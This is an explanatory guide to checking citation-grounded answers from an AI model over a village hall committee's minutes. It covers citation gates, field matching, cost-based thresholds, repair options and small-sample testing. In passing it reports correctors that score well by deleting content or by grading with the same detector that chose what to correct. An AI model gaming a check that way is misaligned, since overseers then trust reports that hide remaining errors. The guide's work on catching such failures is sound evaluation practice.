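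1. Every source it lists exists.
2. Every name it lists is on a list of allowed names.
3. Every number it lists exactly matches one on a list of allowed numbers.
4. The claim cites the right type of record. A claim that a card's annual fee is worthwhile, for example, has to cite the record showing how much spending covers the fee.

If claims failed, the model received the errors and had one chance to correct them. The table shows how many claims still failed each gate across 150 explanations per model. Some claims failed more than one gate.

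| Model | Source | Name | Number | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 43 | 97 | 652 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3 | 84 | 753 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 841 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never listed a source, name or number that didn't exist, but about 46% of its claims failed because they cited the wrong type of record. In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that failed the fourth gate cited a record. Of the 40 about fees, 25 cited a record of the best card for a spending category.

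Part of this failure comes from the instructions, because the first prompt didn't specify which type of record each claim needed. The error messages did include this, but the models still made the mistake. Three raters reviewed 25 of the rejected citations, and a majority agreed with the rejection in 22 cases. Gupta cautions that a claim that fails a check isn't necessarily false. For instance, the third gate rejected "2400.0" because the list contained "2400.00".

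The gates are weaker against misattribution. The lists of allowed names and numbers cover all the evidence together, and no gate tests whether a given number belongs to a given name. The heating answer could list Record B as its source, the committee as its name, and "7 to 4" and "£14,800" as its numbers. It would pass all four gates, because every item exists and Record B is the right type of record for a claim about a decision.

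The program could prevent this error with a small change, accepting only numbers that appear in the cited record. It would then reject "7 to 4", because Record B doesn't contain it. But an assistant could still swap two votes within one record, such as the votes on a motion and on an amendment to it. To prevent that, the program would also have to check what each number refers to.

### Comparing the claim field by field

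A committee can store each decision in separate fields, one for each kind of information, and give a motion and its amendment separate entries. A program then splits the assistant's claim into the same fields.

| Field | Record A | Record B | Heating answer | Compared with Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2019 | 11 June 2021 | June 2021 | Match |
| Motion | Repair the hall roof | Replace the hall heating | Replace the hall heating | Match |
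| Votes for | 7 | 6 | 7 | Conflict |
| Votes against | 4 | 5 | 4 | Conflict |
| Cost | £18,400 | £14,800 | £14,800 | Match |

The comparison takes four steps.

1. A language model copies the details of the answer into the fields. It shouldn't see the records while it does this, because it might fill in the correct vote and hide the error.
2. A program finds the record of the decision by its motion and date, not by the vote or cost it is checking.
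3. The program compares each field by a suitable rule. "June 2021" matches 11 June 2021, and "£14.8k" equals £14,800. Votes for and against have to match in that order.
4. If any field conflicts, the claim fails. If the answer gives a detail that the record's fields lack, the program marks that detail as unchecked.

The program never compares the claimed vote with the roof vote, so their resemblance can't mislead it. It can also report that Record B gives the vote as 6 to 5. The same method catches a swapped price and, if the proposer and seconder have separate fields, an answer that swaps their names.

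Financial checkers already work this way. *VeriFin* (2026) accepts a figure as evidence only if its accounting concept, period and unit all match a fact the company filed. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model fill in such details for each number and copy out a supporting quotation. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. Fixed rules then accept the claim, reject it or abstain. The quotation check stops the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still copy a real quotation and assign it to the wrong year.

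Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify and a language-model judge on 357 answers to complex financial questions, of which 190 were wrong. The judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers and FinVerify accepted 21. But of the 167 correct answers, FinVerify accepted only 69, rejected 65 and abstained on 33, while the judge accepted 155. FinVerify also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers designed its checks around these same errors and gave it tables that the judge didn't have.

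FinVerify worked best where companies had already filed their figures as labelled facts. There it accepted one of 96 wrong answers and rejected 17 correct ones. On two collections with only passages and tables, 89% of the answers it accepted were correct in one and 92% in the other, compared with 85% and 93% for the judge. Operators can therefore expect the most benefit for facts that are already in reliable fields.

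### Putting minutes into fields

Minutes rarely come in that form. For *CitiLink-Minutes*, Campos, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) marked the dates, participants, subjects and votes by hand in 120 sets of minutes from six Portuguese councils. They also linked these details, for example by connecting a councillor to a decision with the label "in favour". Votes and decisions often appeared within long narrative passages, and formats differed between councils.

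Automatic extraction is faster but less reliable. Evans, Silvano and colleagues (2026), in *VotIE*, trained models to find voting details in the same minutes. The best had an F1 score of 93.2 out of 100 on councils whose style it had learned. A similar model's score, under more lenient marking, fell from 94.1 to between 31.3 and 80.3 on councils left out of its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on unfamiliar councils, but 40% of its errors in the main test were details it had wrongly added. In a related project, Silva (2026), in *CitiLink*, found that Gemini scored 0.84 out of 1 on general meeting details but only 0.67 on how each councillor voted.

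Extraction can itself cause misattribution. When one passage describes both a motion and an amendment, the models that Evans and colleagues trained can mark all the voters but can't connect each one to the right vote. If the amendment's count ends up in the motion's field, the checker will pass answers that repeat the mistake and reject correct ones. A village hall committee makes so few decisions that someone can check the fields by hand. The program should also store the original sentence beside each field for anyone who doubts a verdict.

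### Where the comparison fails

An assistant might paraphrase loosely and write that the heating "scraped through by a single vote" or cost "about £15,000". Both statements are fair, but neither contains a value from Record B. The program needs one rule that subtracts 5 from 6 and another that sets how much rounding "about" allows. The layer has to fall back on a judge for wording that no rule covers.

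In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) show how much exact matching can miss. They had a language model write social workers' notes from structured facts, then searched the notes for those facts. Word matching found 68.7% of the concrete facts and 41.3% of the less concrete ones, while a language-model judge found support for 81.3% overall. Paraphrase probably explains much of the difference, although the judge may have accepted some facts that the notes didn't support.

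A loose search can check a claim against the wrong record. Suppose the committee had also voted 7 to 4 in April 2021 to postpone replacing the heating. If the assistant writes, without a date, that the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace it, the search may select the April record. The vote count then matches, and the false claim passes. The program should find every decision about the heating and compare what the committee decided to do as well as the subject. If two records still fit, it should leave the claim undecided.

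Choosing the record with the most matching fields can select the wrong one. An undated claim that the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the heating for £18,400 matches Record A on the vote and the cost, but matches Record B only on the motion. The program would select Record A, the roof decision, and report that the assistant had named the wrong project.

**Facts outside the fields.** The fields above have no place for a reason, so the program can't check whether the committee replaced the heating because the boiler had failed. If every field matches, the answer passes with the reason unchecked. VERITYGATE had this problem when a model used a phrase that wasn't on the allowed list but declared no names or numbers. The gates had nothing to inspect and passed the claim, though all three human raters rejected it. As a simple safeguard, a separate program can list every name, number and date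 in the answer and mark any that didn't reach a field. It won't find reasons, so a judge still needs to check the rest of the sentence against the minutes.

If the judge is also given the fields, a gap in them can mislead it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges could catch answers that cited outdated internet standards. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such answers when given only the texts of the old and new standards. Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine after the researchers added a line from a database, which was incomplete and so wrongly listed the old standards as still in force.

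Changing the line to "no replacement recorded" didn't help, even though the new wording was true. Labelling it as an unverified note restored most of the catches for both models, but false alarms also rose again. For a committee, the equivalent would be an empty field for later amendments. It is safer to leave blank fields out of the judge's prompt and supply the relevant minutes instead.

### Letting a program insert the values

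Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents should insert values from their result files instead of retyping them. An assistant can do the same. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes applications in which the model writes a placeholder and ordinary code replaces it with a number or term. For the heating question, the model might write "The committee approved the new heating by [Record B: votes for] to [Record B: votes against]", and the code would fill in 6 and 5.

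This prevents copying errors, but the model can still choose a placeholder from Record A. The program can catch that by requiring every placeholder in a claim about one decision, including the one for the motion, to come from the same record. If the model writes "heating" in its own words and takes everything else from Record A, the claim will pass this check and still be wrong.

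## Setting thresholds, handling flagged claims and testing the layer

A verification layer can pass a false claim, which a member may then act on, or flag a true one, which a volunteer may spend five minutes looking up. Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, so an operator should work out how many of each to expect before setting it.

### What happens to 1,000 claims

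Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. Its checker keeps 89.1% of supported claims and catches 66.6% of unsupported ones, the average rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for Reader A.

The checker passes about 802 of the 900 supported claims and wrongly flags the other 98. It flags about 67 of the 100 unsupported claims and passes the other 33. About 60% of its roughly 165 flags are therefore wrong, and about 4% of the 835 claims it passes are unsupported.

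People read whole answers, so the error rate per answer matters as well as the rate per claim. If 4% of passed claims are unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that all eight passed claims in an answer are supported is 0.96⁸, or 72%. The other 28% of eight-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim that the layer has approved.

For GauntletScore, the same two rates are 81.9% and 77.2%. The table compares the two checkers, first using their average catch rates and then assuming that 80 of the 100 unsupported claims are near-true. The catch rates for those 80 come from the news summaries with one wrong detail, where Reader A caught 36.8% and GauntletScore caught 57.9%.

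| Checker and type of error | Claims flagged | False alarms | Unsupported claims passed | Share of passed claims | Eight-claim answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, average errors | 165 | 98 | 33 | 4.0% | 28% |
| GauntletScore, average errors | 240 | 163 | 23 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Reader A, mostly near-true | 141 | 98 | 57 | 6.7% | 42% |
| GauntletScore, mostly near-true | 225 | 163 | 38 | 4.9% | 33% |

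When most errors are near-true, Reader A misses more than half of the unsupported claims. The last two rows are rough estimates because the near-true catch rates come from only 57 summaries, but a committee whose minutes all look alike should plan for results closer to those rows than to the averages.

The last column is probably too high, because errors tend to cluster. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) counted unsupported claims in the answers of eight retrieval-grounded systems to legal questions. One of the weakest systems made 154 unsupported claims in 168 answers about a national civil code. Those errors would have affected around 60% of the answers if they had been spread at random, but they affected only 46%, with an average of two per affected answer. Clustering leaves more answers without errors, but it also means that a reader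 who finds one error should suspect the rest of the answer.

### Why a better assistant makes flags less reliable

The example assumed that 10% of claims were unsupported. This share, the base rate, has a large effect on how much a flag means:

odds that a flag is right = (unsupported claims ÷ supported claims) × (catch rate ÷ false alarm rate).

For Reader A, the second ratio is 66.6 ÷ 10.9, or 6.1. With 100 unsupported claims and 900 supported ones, the odds are 6.1 ÷ 9, or 0.68 to 1, a probability of 40%.

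| Share of claims unsupported | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 72% | 13.8% |

If the committee switches to a more careful assistant, the same checker will raise nearly as many false alarms as before and find fewer real errors. Volunteers may then learn to ignore it. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports an extreme case from tools that check the references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms. When 1% to 2% are bad, even the best tool tested raises four or five false alarms for each bad reference it catches.

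Real base rates vary widely. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the average share of unsupported claims ranged from 1.2% to 17.9%, and the share of answers with at least one such claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution. For several systems, the paper reports more answers with contradicted claims than with unsupported claims of any kind, which should be impossible if it judged both against the same text. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a working Korean financial assistant. Human assessors marked 960 of the assistant's 2,265 responses as faulty in some way. Experts then inspected 434 of those and confirmed that 224 contained hallucinations, which suggests that about 22% of all responses did.

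An operator can't assume that any of these numbers apply to the hall's assistant. The only way to learn its base rate is to label a random sample of its answers before they reach the checker.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Let p be the probability that a claim is supported, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing an unsupported claim. Flagging the claim costs p × F on average, and passing it costs (1 − p) × M. Passing is cheaper when

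p > M ÷ (M + F).

If a false alarm takes a volunteer five minutes and a missed error causes 45 minutes of trouble, M is nine times F and the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Vectara recommends 0.5 for its detector, HHEM, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. If the score is an accurate probability, an operator who uses that threshold is in effect treating a false alarm as being as bad as a missed error.

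*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared a language model's support scores with human labels on 6,921 claims from answers that another detector had already flagged.

| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught, of 1,206 | Supported claims flagged, of 5,715 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 |
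| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 |

Only 83 of the 534 claims scored between 0.10 and 0.50 were unsupported, whereas at least half would have been if the scores were accurate probabilities. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 therefore added 5.4 false alarms for each extra error caught, and raising it again to 0.90 added 10.6. An operator who considers a missed error as bad as eight false alarms would benefit from raising the threshold to 0.50, but not from raising it further to 0.90.

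This kind of count is safer than the formula because it doesn't depend on accurate scores. It also works for choosing between checkers. In the example of 1,000 claims, GauntletScore catches 10.6 more errors than Reader A but raises 64.8 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about six false alarms. This break-even point falls to 3.4 if most errors are near-true, and rises to about 33 if only 2% of claims are unsupported.

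Operators have to take the count from their own records, because the share of claims a checker flags can differ by task. At a threshold of 0.50, the checker in the study by Mulakkayala and colleagues flagged 49.6% of claims in answers to questions but 34.3% of claims in summaries.

### What courts add to the cost

Some mistakes cause far more than an hour of trouble. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow retroactive claims. When he claimed the discount, Air Canada refused and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

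A German court has rejected the defence that the operator of an assistant that cites sources would most likely try. Google's AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held the company directly liable, calling the summaries "the defendant's own statements". Google said it planned to appeal, according to Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

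Neither ruling binds a village hall committee in Britain, and both involved large companies, but they show which false claims can be expensive. A wrong hire charge may lead somebody to spend money, and a false statement that a named treasurer misused funds could do lasting harm. An error about who seconded a motion in 1987 is unlikely to do much harm. A layer can use a separate threshold for each kind of claim, and the Munich ruling suggests that linking to the minutes is a poor substitute for a strict threshold.

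For court filings, a sensible threshold means checking almost everything. Hobbs and Hinson cite a California appeals court that fined an attorney $5,000 over a citation to a case that doesn't exist. If looking up a citation costs $20, a figure invented for this example, the formula gives a threshold of 5,000 ÷ 5,020, or 0.996. A lawyer should then look up any citation with more than about a 0.4% chance of being false. In September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit similarly proposed that a person verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

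### What to do with a flagged claim

When the layer flags the heating answer, the committee has five choices.

| Action | What the member sees | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the claim | The answer without the vote | Side details in a long answer |
| Correct it | "The committee voted 6 to 5" | Values that a program can copy from the right record |
| Show the record beside it | The answer, a warning and the text of Record B | Short records that a member can read quickly |
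| Decline to answer | "I could not confirm the vote" | Questions the minutes don't cover |
| Send it to a person | A note that the secretary will reply | Money, rules and statements about named people |

Deleting a flagged claim is the safest way to remove an error, but it can also remove the part the member wanted. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three repairs on 916 answers. The first deleted each flagged claim, the second tried to replace it with a passage from the source, and the third had a model rewrite it. The second and third deleted the claim if the new text failed a check. The last column gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B, one of their three automatic judges.

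| Repair | Claims left in the answers | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The judges disagreed widely about the size of the improvement and found fault with most of the answers that people had marked as clean. They agreed on the order of the three repairs, but the researchers point out that a system can always improve this kind of score by deleting more text.

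In one of their examples, an assistant wrote that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the prison term, which was lost when the claim was deleted but kept when it was rewritten. Replacement went wrong in a restaurant review, where the program replaced a claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance with a complaint about the menu.

False alarms make automatic repair even riskier. The pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that human labellers had marked as clean, and when it deleted flagged claims, it removed an average of 2.7 from each of these edited answers. The labellers may have missed errors in some of those claims, but it is hard to believe that they missed errors in most of them.

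**Correction can create errors.** Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited a system that checked answers against heart-disease guidelines and rewrote the claims it rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory, and a smaller model checked them. The researchers examined all 606 initial flags by hand and found that only 284 were real errors. In another 235 cases, the checker had flagged a claim that agreed with the guidelines. Most of the remaining claims were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guidelines.

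They then grouped repeated versions of the same claim. The system cleanly corrected 38 of 59 real errors. The checker had also wrongly rejected 75 claims, and the system rewrote 15 of these into errors. In the final answers, 49 of the claims that the checker still rejected were wrong, and correction had introduced 17 of those errors.

The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging. A doctor reviewed a sample of accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found errors at an estimated rate of 3.2%. At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 450 errors, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. Most would stay in the answers, because the system rewrites only what it flags. Every error the doctor found was a near miss, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where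 the guideline gives 170.

**Some of the time spent reviewing flags may be better spent on claims that passed.** At five minutes each, the 165 flags from Reader A would take nearly 14 hours to review, and the 240 from GauntletScore would take 20. Masimov and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck 300 accepted claims, and it disputed 11. The doctor found 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 that both models had accepted. A committee could send a person the claims on which two checkers disagree, starting with those about money.

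**Declining is often the right action, and assistants seem to do it too rarely.** Among the 224 confirmed hallucinations in the Korean financial service, *K-FinHallu* lists 65 cases where the assistant answered but should have declined, and 11 where it declined but should have answered. But if the layer refuses whenever it raises a flag, false alarms will make the assistant decline many questions that the minutes answer.

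For most flagged claims in a village archive, the best default is to show the member the record entry itself, not a link to it. The member can then see the correct vote if the claim was wrong, and loses only a few seconds if the flag was a mistake. Automatic correction is reasonable when the program has matched the decision and can copy the value from its field.

### Vectara's claim of less than 1%

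Vendors claim much better results than these for commercial correctors. Vectara (2025) announced in May that its Hallucination Corrector "consistently" reduced the hallucination rates of models with fewer than 7 billion weights to less than 1%. The press release doesn't name the test set or detector, or give the sample size. SiliconANGLE put the figure at about 0.9% and attributed it to Vectara's initial testing. Vectara's product announcement contains no error rates.

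Vectara's other publications give some idea of its methods. *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which the company corrected summaries by 15 models and scored them before and after with HHEM, its own detector. Vectara later released a public testing kit, described in *HCMBench*, and used it to score two versions of the product by majority vote among HHEM, a MiniCheck model and a judge running on Llama 3.3 70B. This is a better test because a majority needs at least one vote from a model that Vectara didn't build. But the scoring is still entirely automatic, and the post doesn't connect its results to the figure of less than 1%.

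Using HHEM to grade the corrector is a problem because HHEM also decides what to correct. According to VentureBeat, the corrector runs when HHEM's hallucination score passes a threshold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an unsupported claim and the detector catches 70. The corrector edits those 70 until they pass the detector. The rate measured by the detector is then 0%, although at least 30 faulty summaries remain. Vectara may have avoided this problem, but none of these publications names the detector used to measure the 0.9%.

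A corrector can also lower the rate by removing content. Vectara's documentation page *Hallucination Correctors* includes an example in which the product replaces a statement that the Earth has three moons with empty text. That is the right result there, but an assistant that answered every question with empty text would have a perfect score. Vectara's early experiment included a less obvious failure. A model had summarised the plot of the film *Poseidon*, although the source didn't describe the plot, and the corrector replaced the summary with the film's budget and box-office takings. The source supported the new text, but the text was no longer about the plot.

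Vectara's claim could still be accurate by the company's own measure. A buyer should ask for a sample of corrected answers that people have labelled, and for the share of correct claims that the product changed. One of the product's several display options keeps the original answer and shows the correction as a suggestion. This suits minutes better than silent replacement because the member can see both versions of the vote.

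### When a claim becomes its own evidence

A checker can look perfect in a test because its archive contains the test claims. *CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) compared several ways of screening true and fabricated content. One retrieved evidence from an archive and tested whether that evidence implied the claim. The paper scored each method with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 if the method's verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 if they are always right.

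The entailment check scored 1.0 on 124 items from a specialised subject when the test claims were left in the archive, because it could retrieve each true claim as evidence for itself. When Hadley removed each claim from the archive before testing it, the score fell to 0.41. The check still caught every fabrication, but it rejected 72% of the true claims because nothing else in the archive supported them. Those two rates give a balanced accuracy of 64%.

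The 72% figure applies to true claims that no independent record supports, such as a vote at a meeting whose minutes have gone missing. It doesn't mean that an entailment check would reject most true statements about the hall. Record B, for example, is legitimate evidence for the heating vote, and the checker should have access to it. Hadley used a single archive, about a framework he created, so another archive could give quite different numbers.

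This leak could easily happen in a community's archive. Suppose the assistant drafts the hall's newsletter and wrongly writes that the heating proposal passed by 7 to 4. If somebody adds the newsletter to the archive, the checker can later cite it as support for the same mistake. The committee should keep the assistant's writing, its stored answers and all test claims out of the collection the checker searches.

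### A test for the hall's assistant

The committee can find out how well the layer handles the committee's own minutes by running a test built from real records. Published catch rates don't measure this.

1. **Write true claims.** Take decisions from across the archive and state each in one sentence. Word some closely to the minutes and some loosely.
2. **Change one detail at a time.** Give each true claim several false versions of about the same length and style. Take the wrong values from similar records, since those are the ones an assistant is likely to confuse.
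3. **Add the assistant's own errors.** Collect them from complaints and from a random sample of its answers. Score them separately, because invented errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.
4. **Label everything twice.** Two people should apply the written labelling rule without seeing the checker's verdicts, then settle their disagreements.
5. **Set the threshold on one half and test on the other.** A threshold chosen on the test claims will look better than it is. Split by record, so that versions of the same decision don't appear in both halves.
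6. **Run the whole layer.** Let it search for its own evidence, and note when it misses the right record. A test that supplies Record B can't reveal a failed search.
7. **Review some claims that passed in live use.** Flags alone will never reveal what the checker misses.

For the heating decision, step 2 might produce these claims:

| Type of change | False claim |
|---|---|
| Vote from another decision | In June 2021 the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the heating. |
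| Price from another decision | In June 2021 the committee agreed to replace the heating for £18,400. |
| Date from another decision | In March 2019 the committee voted 6 to 5 to replace the heating. |
| Decision reversed | In June 2021 the committee voted 6 to 5 against replacing the heating. |

The second labeller is worth the trouble because original labels can miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels in RAGTruth with a refined set. In 676 cases the original labels marked no error and the refined set marked at least one. In one missed error, a model reported that an illness had affected 100 passengers and 5 crew, when it had affected 95 passengers and 5 crew. A checker that flagged this error would have been scored as wrong under the original labels.

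Step 7 can favour doubtful claims if the committee weights the results afterwards. In the cardiology audit, the second model had agreed with 289 of 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The doctor reviewed 89 of the first group and found 2 errors, then reviewed all 11 of the second and found 3. The estimated error rate is

(289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%.

Simply dividing 5 errors by 100 reviewed claims would give 5%, because the sample contained too many disputed claims.

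### How little 20 or 50 cases prove

Suppose the checker catches 18 of 20 altered claims. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the catch rate and n is the number of cases. This gives a range of 77% to 103%, although a catch rate can't exceed 100%. If the checker catches all 20, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the checker never misses an altered claim. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. In its simulations with 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

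The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a checker that catches 90% of the test claims, it gives these ranges.

| Unsupported claims tested | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

With 20 cases, the committee can't tell a checker that misses 3% of errors from one that misses 30%. Even a perfect result isn't conclusive, because a checker that misses one error in ten will still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. Fifty cases spread evenly over five types of error give only ten of each, as in the first row of the table, and the overall rate could hide a complete failure on swapped votes. Measuring a catch rate near 90% to within about five points takes around 140 cases for each type.

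A small archive may not have enough decisions for that. The committee can write several false claims about each decision, but 140 claims about ten decisions provide less information than 140 claims about different decisions, and the Wilson interval will be too narrow. The committee should then report the greater uncertainty and keep people checking the claims where an error would do serious harm. False alarm rates need their own intervals, based on the number of true claims tested.

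The committee should repeat the test whenever it changes the assistant's model, the checker, the prompt or the way it cuts up the minutes, and after any large addition to the archive. A supplier may also change a hosted model, so the committee should record the version it tested. Using the same claims each time makes small changes easier to interpret, because only the claims whose verdicts changed matter. If a new checker catches six errors the old one missed but misses two the old one caught, the catch rate on a test of 50 claims rises by eight points. But if the two checkers were equally good, eight changed verdicts would still split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.
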